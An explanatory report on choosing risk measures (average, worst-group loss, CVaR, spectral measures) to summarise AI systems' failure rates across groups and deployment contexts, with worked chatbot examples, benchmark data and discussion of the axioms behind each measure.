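# Choosing a Risk Measure for AI Performance Across Groups and Deployment Contexts

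## What does it mean to sum up an AI system's performance over groups and settings?

An AI system rarely fails at the same rate for everyone. A medical chatbot may give sound advice in English but poor advice in Zulu, and a program that reads X-rays well in one hospital may read them badly in another. A risk measure is a rule that turns such a set of failure rates into one number, which people use to compare systems, decide whether one is fit for release, or train a new one. The most familiar risk measure is the average. The main alternatives are the worst-group loss, which is the loss for the group the system serves worst; conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the mean loss over a chosen fraction of the worst cases or groups; and spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages that give worse losses at least as much weight as better ones. These rules can rank the same systems differently,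 so the choice of rule can affect which system is chosen.

### From single answers to a risk profile

A medical chatbot might serve five groups of users, each speaking a different language. A patient describes some symptoms, the chatbot gives advice, and a doctor later marks the advice as acceptable or not. The mark determines the loss, a number that is higher the worse the system did on one case. The simplest loss is 0 for acceptable advice and 1 for a failure. With this loss, a group's average loss is its failure rate, so 12 failures in 100 conversations give an average loss of 0.12, or 12%.

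The list of the five averages is the system's risk profile. A group is any set of people, or of cases about them, for which someone measures performance separately. The arithmetic is the same for deployment contexts, the settings in which people use a system, so a list of averages for five hospitals instead of five languages would also be a risk profile. Benchmark designers use the same kind of list under other names. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) calls it an "evaluation profile", whose entries can be a model's losses on different tasks.

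Suppose a health service has to choose among three such chatbots. The five groups are equal in size, and the failure rates, in percent, are these:

| System | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

No system in the table does at least as well as the others for every group. If one did, we could choose it without a risk measure. A beats B for four groups but fails twice as often as B for group 5. C has the lowest failure rates in the table, for groups 1 and 2, but fails 9% of the time for two other groups. Someone in group 1 would pick C, someone in group 4 would pick A, and someone in group 5 would pick B.

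Real profiles have the same awkward shape. The HealMed Research Team (2026), in *HealMed*, tested 14 language models on medical questions in nine languages, with doctors and other medical experts revising every translation. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B-it, came out almost level overall. Averaging the team's published accuracies over its six sets of multiple-choice and inference questions, and subtracting from 100, gives these error rates:

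| Language | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 23.0 | 29.2 |
| German | 24.9 | 30.6 |
| Spanish | 25.0 | 30.3 |
| Portuguese | 25.8 | 30.2 |
| Japanese | 29.0 | 33.0 |
| Chinese | 28.6 | 35.1 |
| Thai | 29.6 | 34.6 |
| Swahili | 54.7 | 38.7 |
| Zulu | 74.3 | 50.2 |
| Plain average | 35.0 | 34.7 |

Qwen makes fewer errors in seven of the nine languages, but in Zulu it gets about three questions in four wrong, while Gemma gets half wrong. The test itself may account for some of this 24-point gap, but far from all of it. Both models answered the same questions, and replacing machine translations with the experts' versions changed measured accuracy in Zulu by only 5.8 points on average, up or down.

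### Why people want one number, and what it leaves out

The most visible reason to sum up performance is to rank systems on a leaderboard. Two profiles that cross, as A's and B's do, have no order until someone combines the entries in each. Most designers use the plain mean. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), it is the default in prominent collections of language tasks such as GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, despite long-standing complaints that it is sensitive to outliers and adds up scores that may not be comparable.

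A release decision needs a single number, and a rule such as "failure rate below 5%" can't be applied until someone specifies which failure rate. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the general problem as choosing a design so that some uncertain quantity is as low as possible or stays under a threshold. A risk measure makes both versions of the problem well defined by reducing the uncertain quantity to a single number.

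Training is the least visible use and probably the one with the largest effect. A training procedure adjusts a model to lower one quantity. In the standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), that quantity is the average loss on the training data, which stands in for the unknown average over future cases. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, point out that the average is only one property of the distribution of losses. They attribute its dominance to convenience and precedent, and argue that engineers should treat the choice of property as a design decision. They list decent performance for under-represented groups and resilience to rare catastrophes among the things a good average does not guarantee.

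In an example of Royset's, two decisions lead to uncertain costs with the same mean, minus one third, so the mean ranks them equal. Yet the cost can reach 1 under one decision and never exceeds one third under the other. Any single number loses some information in this way, and a summary of a risk profile also doesn't show who bears the loss. If group 5's 12% loss in system A were swapped with group 1's loss, the average and the worst-group loss would stay the same, provided the groups were of equal size.

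The profile loses information even before it is summarised. A rate of 12% in group 5 could mean that every patient there runs the same 12% risk of bad advice, or that the chatbot always fails patients with one disease and never fails the rest. It therefore matters whether cases are averaged within groups before the risk measure is applied, and *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) distinguishes a tail measure over all individual cases from one over subgroup averages.

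### What counts as a loss

Two decisions come before choosing a risk measure, and either alone can determine the ranking. The first is what to count as a failure and how severely to score it.

Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, gave Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash the same symptoms (persistent headache, blurred vision and nausea) in six languages. The model rated their severity between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 in every language, but it recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs in English and Arabic and in none in Japanese or Hindi. The study covers one set of symptoms with 30 runs per condition, so 30% means nine runs. The risk profile depends on what counts as a loss. If the loss is a failure to send the patient to emergency care, Japanese and Hindi speakers have a loss of 100% and English speakers 70%. If it is a needless trip to the emergency room, the order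 reverses, and if it is a wrong estimate of severity, the languages are nearly equal. Location also affected the advice. When an English prompt placed the patient in Tokyo, the model recommended the emergency room in 6.7% of runs. The model may have been adapting its advice to local health care, in which case some of the difference might not be a failure. Converting these frequencies into losses therefore requires a medical judgement about the right advice.

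The severity of failures raises the same difficulty. Suppose that in group 5 all of A's failures are unnecessary referrals and all of B's are missed emergencies. If every failure has a loss of 1, B does better in group 5, with an average loss of 0.06 compared with 0.12 for A. If a missed emergency has a loss of 10 and an unnecessary referral still has a loss of 1, B's average loss rises to 0.60 while A's stays at 0.12.

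Most safety tests ignore the severity of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied on pass-or-fail proportions as their main or only metric. Only 36 distinguished levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Averaging severity scores may also mislead. On a scale from 1 to 5, an average assumes that the step from 4 to 5 adds as much harm as the step from 1 to 2, but nothing ensures that it does.

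### How much weight each group gets

The second decision is how much each group counts. An average requires this decision too, because its weights determine whose failures matter most, yet people often treat it as the neutral option.

In the earlier example of systems A and B, if group 5 makes up a share *s* of all patients and the other four groups make up the rest, A's average failure rate is 12*s* + 2(1 − *s*), or 2 + 10*s* percent. B's is 6% whatever the shares. With five equal groups, *s* is 0.2 and A has the lower average failure rate, at 4% against B's 6%. If group 5 makes up half the patients, B's is lower, at 6% against 7%. The two tie when group 5's share is 40%. The ranking changes with the mix of patients alone, since the chatbots and the use of an average stay the same.

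There are at least three defensible ways to set the weights. Weighting by population share counts every person equally. Equal weights count every group equally, so a member of a small group counts for more than a member of a large one. Weighting by expected use counts every conversation equally, so a system's score can improve when the people it serves badly use it less. If bad advice leads group 5 to use system A half as often as the other groups do, A's average falls from 4% to about 3.1%.

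Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, turned the choice between people and groups into a dial. They gave a language *l* with *n* speakers the weight

$$d_l = \frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{l'} n_{l'}^{\tau}}$$

where the exponent τ runs from 0 to 1. At τ = 1 a language with 100 million speakers counts 100 times as much as one with a million. At τ = 0.5 it counts ten times as much, and at τ = 0 the two count the same. Most of the technologies they examined scored much better with weights by speakers than with equal weights. The priorities for future work moved as well. Weights by speakers put Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish near the top, intermediate weights brought up languages such as Amharic, Bambara and Yoruba, and weights close to equal favoured small and sometimes endangered languages such as North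 Sami and Warlpiri. Nothing in the performance data picks out a value of τ.

The near-tie between Qwen and Gemma in *HealMed* depends on how much weight each language gets. Its plain average gives Swahili and Zulu a combined two ninths of the weight, about 22%. If those two languages instead split 10% equally and the other seven split 90% equally, Qwen's error rate would be 30.3% and Gemma's 33.1%. For a clinic with mostly Zulu-speaking patients, Gemma would have a much lower error rate than Qwen.

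*AlphaEval* (2026), a test of AI agents on workplace tasks, gives six occupational domains equal weight on the grounds that a system ready for production should be competent in every domain. The human resources domain has 11 tasks and the procurement and operations domain has 23, so a task in the first therefore counts about twice as much as a task in the second. The score also depends on how the designers drew the domains. Splitting one of the six in two would raise its combined share of the total from one sixth to two sevenths.

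In other cases, nobody chooses the weights. LMArena is a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, so its overall ranking depends on what visitors happen to ask. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed about 136,000 of these votes on 53 models and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. None of the eight Claude models in the data reached the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. The overall ranking would be a poor guide for a company that wants a model for that work. These results support the paper's description of the choice of prompts as "inherently a value-laden process".

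A test can also give a group no weight by leaving it out. Developers usually test clinical language models on case descriptions written by clinicians. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had 1,000 such cases retold in three voices: a clinical one, one marked by money and work troubles, and one marked by family and tradition. Across 12 open models, the mean error rate was 36.5% in the clinical voice and 46.2% in the other two, although an audit had checked that the retellings kept every original fact. The retellings also differed in length and in how the software generated them, so voice may not explain the whole gap. Whatever the cause, testing in the clinical voice alone gives an error rate of 36.5%, while weighting the three voices equally gives about 43%.

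Choosing weights that match real use can matter more than small differences between systems. When Yu and colleagues combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of how often each kind of request occurs in practice, systems with similar scores differed by up to a factor of ten in implied risk.

### Where the tools came from

The mathematics comes from finance. Banks and insurers need to know how much money to hold against future losses, and Royset traces the study of risk measures to that problem. In the late 1990s their main tool was value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with some small, stated probability. It doesn't measure how large the losses beyond that point are. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a good, or "coherent", measure should have. David Heath, a co-author, complained in a talk of the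 same title that value-at-risk could discourage investors from spreading their money. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, presented a practical way to minimise conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), often by ordinary linear programming, and noted that it would work outside finance.

Machine-learning researchers began using these tools for fairness and robustness around 2018. Holland and Tanabe credit Robert Williamson and Aditya Menon with a clear account of fairness in terms of subgroups' average losses, and trace the idea to earlier work, including that of Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues. Williamson and Menon's 2019 paper applied CVaR to those averages. That same year, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published a method for training a model to do well on the group where it performs worst.

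The move changed what the losses represent. In finance, they are possible outcomes for one portfolio, and the owner bears the only one that happens. In a risk profile, all five losses happen, each to a different group of people. An investor who accepts a small chance of a large loss in return for a better average is risking their own money, whereas a health service that picks system A for its better average is accepting a 12% failure rate on behalf of group 5.

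## How do the four measures turn many failure rates into one number?

Each of the four measures is a weighted average of the groups' losses. They differ in how much weight they give the groups with the highest losses, and this difference alone makes them rank the three chatbots from the previous section in four different orders. The failure rates for the five equal groups are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12% for A, 6% in every group for B, and 1, 1, 3, 9 and 9% for C.

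### The average and the worst group

Suppose there are *n* groups. Write π_g for group *g*'s share of all patients and L_g for its average loss. The two simplest measures are

$$\text{average risk} = \sum_{g} \pi_g L_g, \qquad \text{worst-group loss} = \max_{g} L_g .$$

A's average is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 12)/5 = 4.0%, C's is 4.6% and B's is 6.0%. The worst-group losses are 6% for B, 9% for C and 12% for A, so the ranking reverses. The groups' shares affect the average but not the worst-group loss, which for A stays at 12% however small group 5 is.

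*Fairness risk measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019) treats the group losses as possible values of a random quantity, which leads to the other two measures. Let Z be the average loss of a group picked at random, with probability equal to its share. For chatbot A, Z is 2 with probability 0.8 and 12 with probability 0.2. The average risk is the mean of Z, and the worst-group loss is its maximum. Any formula from finance for an uncertain loss can also be applied to a risk profile.

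### CVaR as a tail mean

CVaR is the mean of Z over the worst fraction α of patients. Let Q(u) be the loss quantile, the lowest number such that at least a share *u* of patients belong to groups with losses no higher than it. Then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} Q(u)\,du .$$

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* notes that CVaR is also called expected shortfall, average value-at-risk and superquantile. With n equally weighted groups and nα a whole number *k*, CVaR is the mean of the *k* highest group losses. At α = 0.4 the tail holds two of the five groups, so CVaR is (12 + 2)/2 = 7% for A, 6% for B and 9% for C. If nα is not a whole number, one group counts only partly. At α = 0.3 the tail holds group 5 and half of another, so A's CVaR is (0.2 × 12 + 0.1 × 2)/0.3, or about 8.7%.

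When groups have tied losses, the value of CVaR can depend on which definition is used. A's tail at α = 0.4 contains group 5 and one of four groups that all have a loss of 2. Many papers define CVaR as the mean of all losses at or above the quantile, which would include all four tied groups and give 4%, the plain average. Williamson and Menon's definition includes only losses strictly above the quantile, which would leave group 5 alone and give 12%, although they acknowledge in a footnote that they gloss over such cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, corrected for ties by counting only as much of the tied mass as fits into the worst fraction α. Finance papers can often avoid the problem by assuming a continuous distribution, as Rockafellar and Uryasev did in 2000, but that assumption cannot hold for a profile of five groups.

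### CVaR as a minimisation

Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that CVaR is also the answer to a small optimisation problem. In terms of the tail fraction,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{t}\left\{\, t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[(Z-t)_+\big] \right\},$$

where (Z − t)₊ is the amount by which Z exceeds the threshold *t*, or zero if it doesn't. Raising *t* by one point adds 1 to the first term. It lowers the second term by the share of patients above *t*, divided by α. Raising *t* therefore pays as long as more than a fraction α of patients are above it, and the best *t* is the quantile where the tail begins.

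For A at α = 0.4, setting *t* = 0 gives 0 + 4/0.4 = 10. At *t* = 2, only group 5 exceeds the threshold, by 10 points, so the mean excess is 2 and the total is 2 + 2/0.4 = 7. At *t* = 6, the total rises to 9. The minimum is 7, the same as the tail mean.

Engineers like this form because they don't need to know beforehand which groups are in the tail. They can adjust the model and *t* together. If the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, the whole expression is convex too, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

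Skipping the minimisation can give a wrong figure. *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (2026) adds a penalty to its training objective for high losses in the worst 30% of groups. One set of groups is three patient cohorts. Thirty percent of three is less than one cohort, so the CVaR is the highest of the three losses. But the paper's formula fixes *t* at an interpolated quantile instead of minimising over *t*. If the losses were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, *t* would be 0.42 and the formula would give 0.62, which is higher than the worst cohort's loss of 0.6.

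### CVaR as a change in the mix of patients

The third form has the most direct meaning for an AI system that serves many groups. Imagine an adversary who can change the mix of patients in order to make the average as bad as possible, but who may not multiply any group's share by more than 1/α. Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, state CVaR over subgroups this way:

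$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{q}\sum_g q_g L_g \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le q_g \le \frac{\pi_g}{\alpha},\;\; \sum_g q_g = 1 .$$

At α = 0.4, the adversary can multiply a group's share by at most 2.5, so each group's share can grow from 20% to 50%. For A, the adversary gives half the weight to group 5 and the rest to groups with a 2% failure rate, which makes the average failure rate 7%. For C, it gives half each to groups 4 and 5, which makes the average 9%. For B, changing the mix does not change the average.

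At α = 1 the factor is 1, so the shares cannot change and CVaR equals the average. At α = 0.2 or below, the adversary can give all the weight to one of the five groups, so CVaR equals the worst-group loss. If the worst group were only 1% of patients, α would have to fall to 0.01 for CVaR to equal that group's loss.

A and B have the same average failure rate when group 5 makes up 40% of patients, as shown in the previous section. That is twice group 5's actual share, so A and B also have the same CVaR at α = 0.5, where the adversary can at most double any group's share. A's average failure rate stays below B's as long as every group's share stays below twice its actual value.

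A short argument connects this form with the minimisation. For any threshold *t* and any permitted shares *q*,

$$\sum_g q_g L_g = t + \sum_g q_g (L_g - t) \le t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_g \pi_g (L_g - t)_+ .$$

The left side is what the adversary achieves with a given *q*, and the right side is the expression that Rockafellar and Uryasev minimise over *t*. The left side therefore never exceeds the right, whichever *q* and *t* are chosen. The two sides are equal when *t* is the quantile and the adversary has put as much weight on the worst groups as their limits allow.

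*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) similarly interprets CVaR over individual cases as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size α. When CVaR is computed over group averages, the tail consists of whole groups, except that the last group may be only partly included.

### Value-at-risk, the threshold without the tail

Value-at-risk is the quantile Q(1 − α). Acerbi and Tasche describe it as the smallest loss among the worst cases, and CVaR as the expected loss among them. At α = 0.4, value-at-risk is 2% for A, 3% for C and 6% for B, so A ranks best. If A's failure rate for group 5 rose from 12% to 100%, its value-at-risk would still be 2%, but its CVaR would rise from 7% to 51%.

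Value-at-risk can also jump when α changes slightly. For C it is 3% at α = 0.4 but 9% at α = 0.39, because the boundary of the tail moves from group 3 to group 4. C's CVaR is 9% at both values and declines smoothly as α grows past 0.4. Acerbi and Tasche identify this sensitivity as a problem for value-at-risk on discontinuous distributions in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*. The jumps are large when there are only a few groups. Value-at-risk never exceeds CVaR at the same α, so a limit on CVaR also limits value-at-risk, but the reverse is not true.

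### Spectral measures

CVaR gives equal weight to everything inside the tail and none to anything outside it. If C's failure rate for group 3 fell from 3% to 1%, its CVaR at α = 0.4 would not change. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, observed that no single α may satisfy an investor who cares about such differences, and proposed a wider family, the spectral risk measures. For losses, the formula is

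$$\rho_\varphi(Z) = \int_0^1 \varphi(u)\,Q(u)\,du ,$$

where the spectrum φ is never negative, never falls as *u* rises, and has a total area of 1. (Acerbi wrote for profits, with the worst outcomes first, so φ falls in that paper. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use the version for losses in safety training for language models.)

If φ(u) = 1 everywhere, the integral is the average. If φ is 0 up to *u* = 1 − α and 1/α above it, the integral is CVaR. A step function with several upward steps gives a mixture of CVaRs (*Distributions or Quantiles?*, 2026). Value-at-risk corresponds to an infinitely tall spike at one point. It is not a spectral measure, because its weight falls back to zero for anything worse than that point.

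A simple spectrum between the average and a tail measure is φ(u) = 2u. To apply it to five equal groups, sort them from best to worst and integrate φ over each fifth of the interval. The *i*-th group gets

$$\int_{(i-1)/5}^{i/5} 2u\,du = \frac{i^2-(i-1)^2}{25} = \frac{2i-1}{25},$$

so the weights are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, each over 25. The values are:

- A: (1×2 + 3×2 + 5×2 + 7×2 + 9×12)/25 = 140/25 = 5.6%
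- B: 6.0%, since every group has the same loss
- C: (1×1 + 3×1 + 5×3 + 7×9 + 9×9)/25 = 163/25 = 6.52%

The spectral value is the average, over many random draws of two groups, of the higher of their two failure rates. The same group can be drawn twice. For A, group 5's weight of 9/25 is the probability that at least one of the two draws is group 5.

The same value is also a weighted average of CVaRs. For five equal groups, it is 20% of the average loss, plus 32% of the CVaR at α = 0.8, 24% of the CVaR at α = 0.6, 16% of the CVaR at α = 0.4, and 8% of the worst-group loss. For A, that is 0.80 + 1.44 + 1.28 + 1.12 + 0.96 = 5.6.

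Formulas meant for large samples can be wrong with so few groups. *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives* (Le, 2026) gives the standard formula, which takes the value of φ at the upper end of each interval and divides it by *n*. With φ(u) = 2u and five groups, those weights add up to 1.2, so B scores 7.2% although it fails 6% of the time for every group. Acerbi's version rescales the weights to add up to 1, but in the profit ordering it gives weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 from worst to best, and A and B tie at 6%. Both formulas approach the right answer as the number of cases grows. For a short list of groups, integrating φ over each interval avoids the error.

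*Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) extends the adversary's game to this whole family. If the adversary can choose any weights, the result is the worst-group loss. Capping each weight gives the mean loss of the *k* worst groups, which Soma and colleagues recommend when a few outlier groups might otherwise dominate. For a spectral measure, the adversary gets a fixed list of weights, such as 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and decides only which group gets which. It always does the most damage by giving the largest weight to the worst group.

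### Two meanings of α

Papers use α in two incompatible ways. In this report, it is the tail fraction, the share of worst cases that are averaged. Elsewhere it is often the confidence level, the share of cases outside the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev's usual levels of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 therefore refer to the worst 10%, 5% and 1%. The Alzheimer's paper sets α = 0.7 to target the worst 30% of groups, whereas in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) a smaller α means a more extreme tail. Confusing the two conventions can cause large errors. For A, "CVaR at 0.8" is 4.5% if 0.8 is the tail fraction and 12% if it is the confidence level.

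As α approaches 1, the measure approaches the average if α is a tail fraction and the maximum if α is a confidence level, so this limit shows which convention a paper uses. It also reveals a slip in Williamson and Menon's paper. Their α is a confidence level, and they correctly say that α near 1 gives the worst-group loss. But their formula for *n* equal groups averages the *k* = ⌈nα⌉ highest losses (nα rounded up), so as α approaches 1 it averages the losses of all the groups.

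The right number follows from the definition. Under their convention the tail contains a share 1 − α of patients, and each group contains a share 1/n, so the tail contains n(1 − α) groups. With five groups and a confidence level of 0.8, that is one group, not four. In terms of the tail fraction used here, the number is nα. Writing *k* for its whole part and L₍₁₎ ≥ L₍₂₎ ≥ … for the losses from worst to best, the general formula for α below 1 is

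$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{n\alpha}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k} L_{(i)} + (n\alpha - k)\,L_{(k+1)}\right].$$

Soma and colleagues' version matches this. The error doesn't affect Williamson and Menon's training objective, which uses the minimisation form with the correct factor, 1/(1 − α).

Le's paper mixes the conventions too. It gives the CVaR spectrum a width of α but a height of 1/(1 − α), so its area is 1 only when α is one half. At α = 0.4 the area is two thirds, and B's 6% would become 4%.

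### Why the four orders differ

| System | Average | Spectral, φ(u) = 2u | CVaR, α = 0.4 | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| B | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 4.6 | 6.52 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Order, best first | A, C, B | A, B, C | B, A, C | B, C, A |

One neighbouring pair swaps places from each column to the next. B's score is the same in every column because its losses are all equal, and any weighted average of equal losses is that same loss.

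B ranks worse than C under the average but better under the spectral measure. C's three good groups have 60% of the weight in the average but only 36% in the spectral measure with φ(u) = 2u. The other 64% goes to the two groups with a 9% failure rate, which add 5.76 points to C's score, almost as much as B's entire score.

A ranks ahead of B under the average and the spectral measure, but behind B under CVaR and the worst-group loss. A has only one bad group, and it scores worse than B once that group's weight passes 0.4. The weight is 0.2 in the average, 0.36 under the spectral measure, 0.5 under CVaR and 1 in the worst-group loss.

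The last reversal, between A and C, happens because A has one bad group and C has two. At α = 0.4 the tail holds two groups, and C is worse because both of its tail groups are bad, while half of A's tail is a group with a 2% failure rate. When the measure depends only on the worst group, A is worse, at 12% against C's 9%.

CVaR alone can produce all four orders if α changes:

| Tail fraction α | Order under CVaR, best first |
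|---|---|
| above 0.72 | A, C, B |
| 0.50 to 0.72 | A, B, C |
| 0.29 to 0.50 | B, A, C |
| below 0.29 | B, C, A |

Choosing CVaR therefore settles little until someone also chooses α.

The measures often disagree less on real systems than on these invented ones. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) scored eleven language models for harm on 901 socially sensitive prompts, and reported both the mean score and the CVaR over the worst 5% of prompts. The two measures rank 54 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. In the remaining pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro has a slightly higher mean than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.463 against 0.449) but a lower CVaR (3.50 against 3.78). That reversal may be noise, since *SHARP* could not statistically separate some neighbouring models.

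Even when the measures rank two models in the same order, the size of the gap between the models can change a decision. Qwen and Gemma are almost tied on the plain average of their nine languages, but Gemma leads by about 5 points under φ(u) = 2u, by 20 on the mean of the two worst languages, and by 24 on the worst language.

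## Do axioms settle which measure is right?

One way to choose a measure is to list the properties that any acceptable measure should have, called axioms, and work out which measures have all of them. Artzner and colleagues did this for financial risk in 1999, and Williamson and Menon did it for losses across groups in 2019. Their axioms exclude the average and admit the other three measures. Researchers who started from other plausible axioms arrived at different measures. No such list settles how to rank the three chatbots. Their failure rates for five equal groups are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12% for A, 6% throughout for B, and 1, 1, 3, 9 and 9% for C.

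### Seven axioms for group losses

Williamson and Menon define a fairness risk measure as any rule that satisfies these seven axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires for groups |
|---|---|
| F1, convexity | If each patient goes at random to one of two systems, the score is no higher than the matching average of the two systems' scores. |
| F2, positive homogeneity | Multiplying every group's loss by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number. |
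| F3, monotonicity | If no group has a higher loss under one system than under another, the first system's score is not higher. |
| F4, lower semicontinuity | If a series of profiles approaches a limit and none scores above some number, the limit doesn't either. |
| F5, translation invariance | Adding the same amount to every group's loss adds that amount to the score. |
| F6, aversity | Unless all groups have the same loss, the score is higher than the average. |
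| F7, law invariance | The score depends on what share of patients faces each loss, not on which groups they belong to. |

A rule that satisfies F1 to F5 is called coherent. Artzner and colleagues use subadditivity instead of convexity. Subadditivity requires that the score of two loss profiles added together never exceed the sum of their scores, and it is equivalent to convexity given F2. F4 is a technical condition that any convex rule satisfies if it gives a finite score to every list of five losses.

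Value-at-risk fails convexity. At α = 0.4, it is the third-lowest loss among five equal-sized groups. Suppose one chatbot fails 10% of the time for groups 1 and 2 and never for the rest, and another does the same for groups 3 and 4. Each scores 0%. If patients are assigned to one or the other at random, four groups have a failure rate of 5%, and the score rises to 5%. Williamson and Menon give a different reason for requiring convexity, which is that without it a developer could lower the total score by splitting a profile into pieces and scoring each separately.

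They defend F2 and F5 as ways of ignoring irrelevant changes. F2 is meant to ensure that counting failures per thousand instead of per hundred doesn't change which system is best, though they call it "desirable but not essential". They justify F5 on the grounds that adding a constant to everyone's loss doesn't change the inequality between groups.

F7 expresses impartiality between groups, but Williamson and Menon also let users replace the population shares with weights that favour a group they consider more important to treat well. F7 also requires less when groups differ in size. If three groups make up 10%, 20% and 70% of patients, swapping two groups' unequal losses changes the distribution of losses across patients, so F7 does not require the score to stay the same. Even a rule that used only the first group's loss as the score would satisfy it. F7 guarantees impartiality only if the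 same rule must apply however the population is divided into groups.

The worst-group loss satisfies all seven axioms, as do CVaR for any α below 1 and every spectral measure whose spectrum φ is not flat. The average satisfies every axiom except aversity.

Williamson and Menon define perfect fairness as equal losses for all groups, and aversity follows from wanting to penalise departures from it. Someone who thinks the average is the right measure therefore has no reason to accept the axiom that excludes it. A measure can also satisfy aversity while barely differing from the average. CVaR at α = 0.99 does, and it gives A, C and B scores of 4.02, 4.64 and 6.00, almost the same as their averages and in the same order.

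### Why monotonicity matters

A simple way to penalise inequality is to add some multiple of the standard deviation to the average. Suppose two equal groups have losses of 0 and 10. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 5, so the average plus twice the standard deviation is 15. Now let the first group's loss rise to 10. The average becomes 10, the standard deviation falls to 0, and the score drops to 10. The score has improved even though one group is worse off and the other is no better off. Training on this measure could reward a developer for harming the better-off group, which philosophers call levelling down.

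Williamson and Menon do exclude measures of this type, but they name the wrong axiom. The average plus a multiple of the standard deviation fails monotonicity, whereas a remark in their paper says it fails convexity. The measure is convex. For two equal groups, the standard deviation is half the absolute difference between the losses, which is a convex function. In general, the standard deviation of a sum never exceeds the sum of the standard deviations.

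A theorem from Rockafellar and Uryasev confirms this. The average plus a penalty is monotonic only if the penalty never exceeds the distance from the average to the worst group's loss. In the example, the penalty is 10 and the distance is 5. With two equal groups, that distance is exactly one standard deviation, so the average plus one standard deviation equals the worst-group loss and is monotonic. With five equal groups, the limit is half a standard deviation. If the losses are 0, 10, 10, 10 and 10, the average is 8 and the standard deviation is 4, but the worst loss is only 2 above the average. A multiple of the standard deviation that is safe for two groups can therefore make the measure improve when a group's loss rises if there are five.

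F3 requires only that harm never improves the score, so CVaR satisfies it even though its score does not change when harm falls on groups that stay outside its tail.

### The axiom behind spectral measures

Only the spectral measures satisfy coherence, law invariance and one more axiom, comonotonic additivity. This axiom requires that when two loss profiles are comonotonic, the score of their sum equals the sum of their scores. Two profiles are comonotonic if no group has a higher loss than another in one profile but a lower loss in the other.

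Suppose A's failures are needless referrals, which account for 2 points in each of groups 1 to 4 and 8 points in group 5, and missed emergencies, which account for the other 4 points in group 5. Group 5 is worst off on both counts. With φ(u) = 2u, referrals score 4.16, missed emergencies score 1.44, and A's total is their sum, 5.60. If the missed emergencies fell on group 1 instead, the total would be 5.28, because they would no longer fall on the group with the most needless referrals. *Extreme Spectral Risk Measures* (2011) describes comonotonic additivity as the limiting case in which diversification has no effect.

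A particular measure may add up in more cases than the axiom requires. *Partial comonotonicity and distortion riskmetrics* (2025) gives the exact condition under which the measure with a given spectrum adds up. CVaR at α = 0.4 is 7 in both versions of the example because its tail is large enough to include both group 1 and group 5.

According to *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017), Shigeo Kusuoka derived the spectral measures from these axioms, while Acerbi constructed them from other risk measures. Eom and Ersal (2026) define a spectral measure by the axioms in *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, which is about steering vehicles around obstacles. The user of their algorithm still has to supply φ.

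Kusuoka also showed what remains without comonotonic additivity. Every law-invariant coherent measure has the form

$$\rho(Z) = \sup_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \int_{(0,1]} \text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)\, d\lambda(\alpha),$$

where each λ is a way of spreading weight over tail fractions and Λ is a set of such weightings. If Λ has one member, the measure is spectral. If it has several, the measure takes whichever gives the highest score. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, interpret the weightings as beliefs about which sizes of subpopulation deserve most concern.

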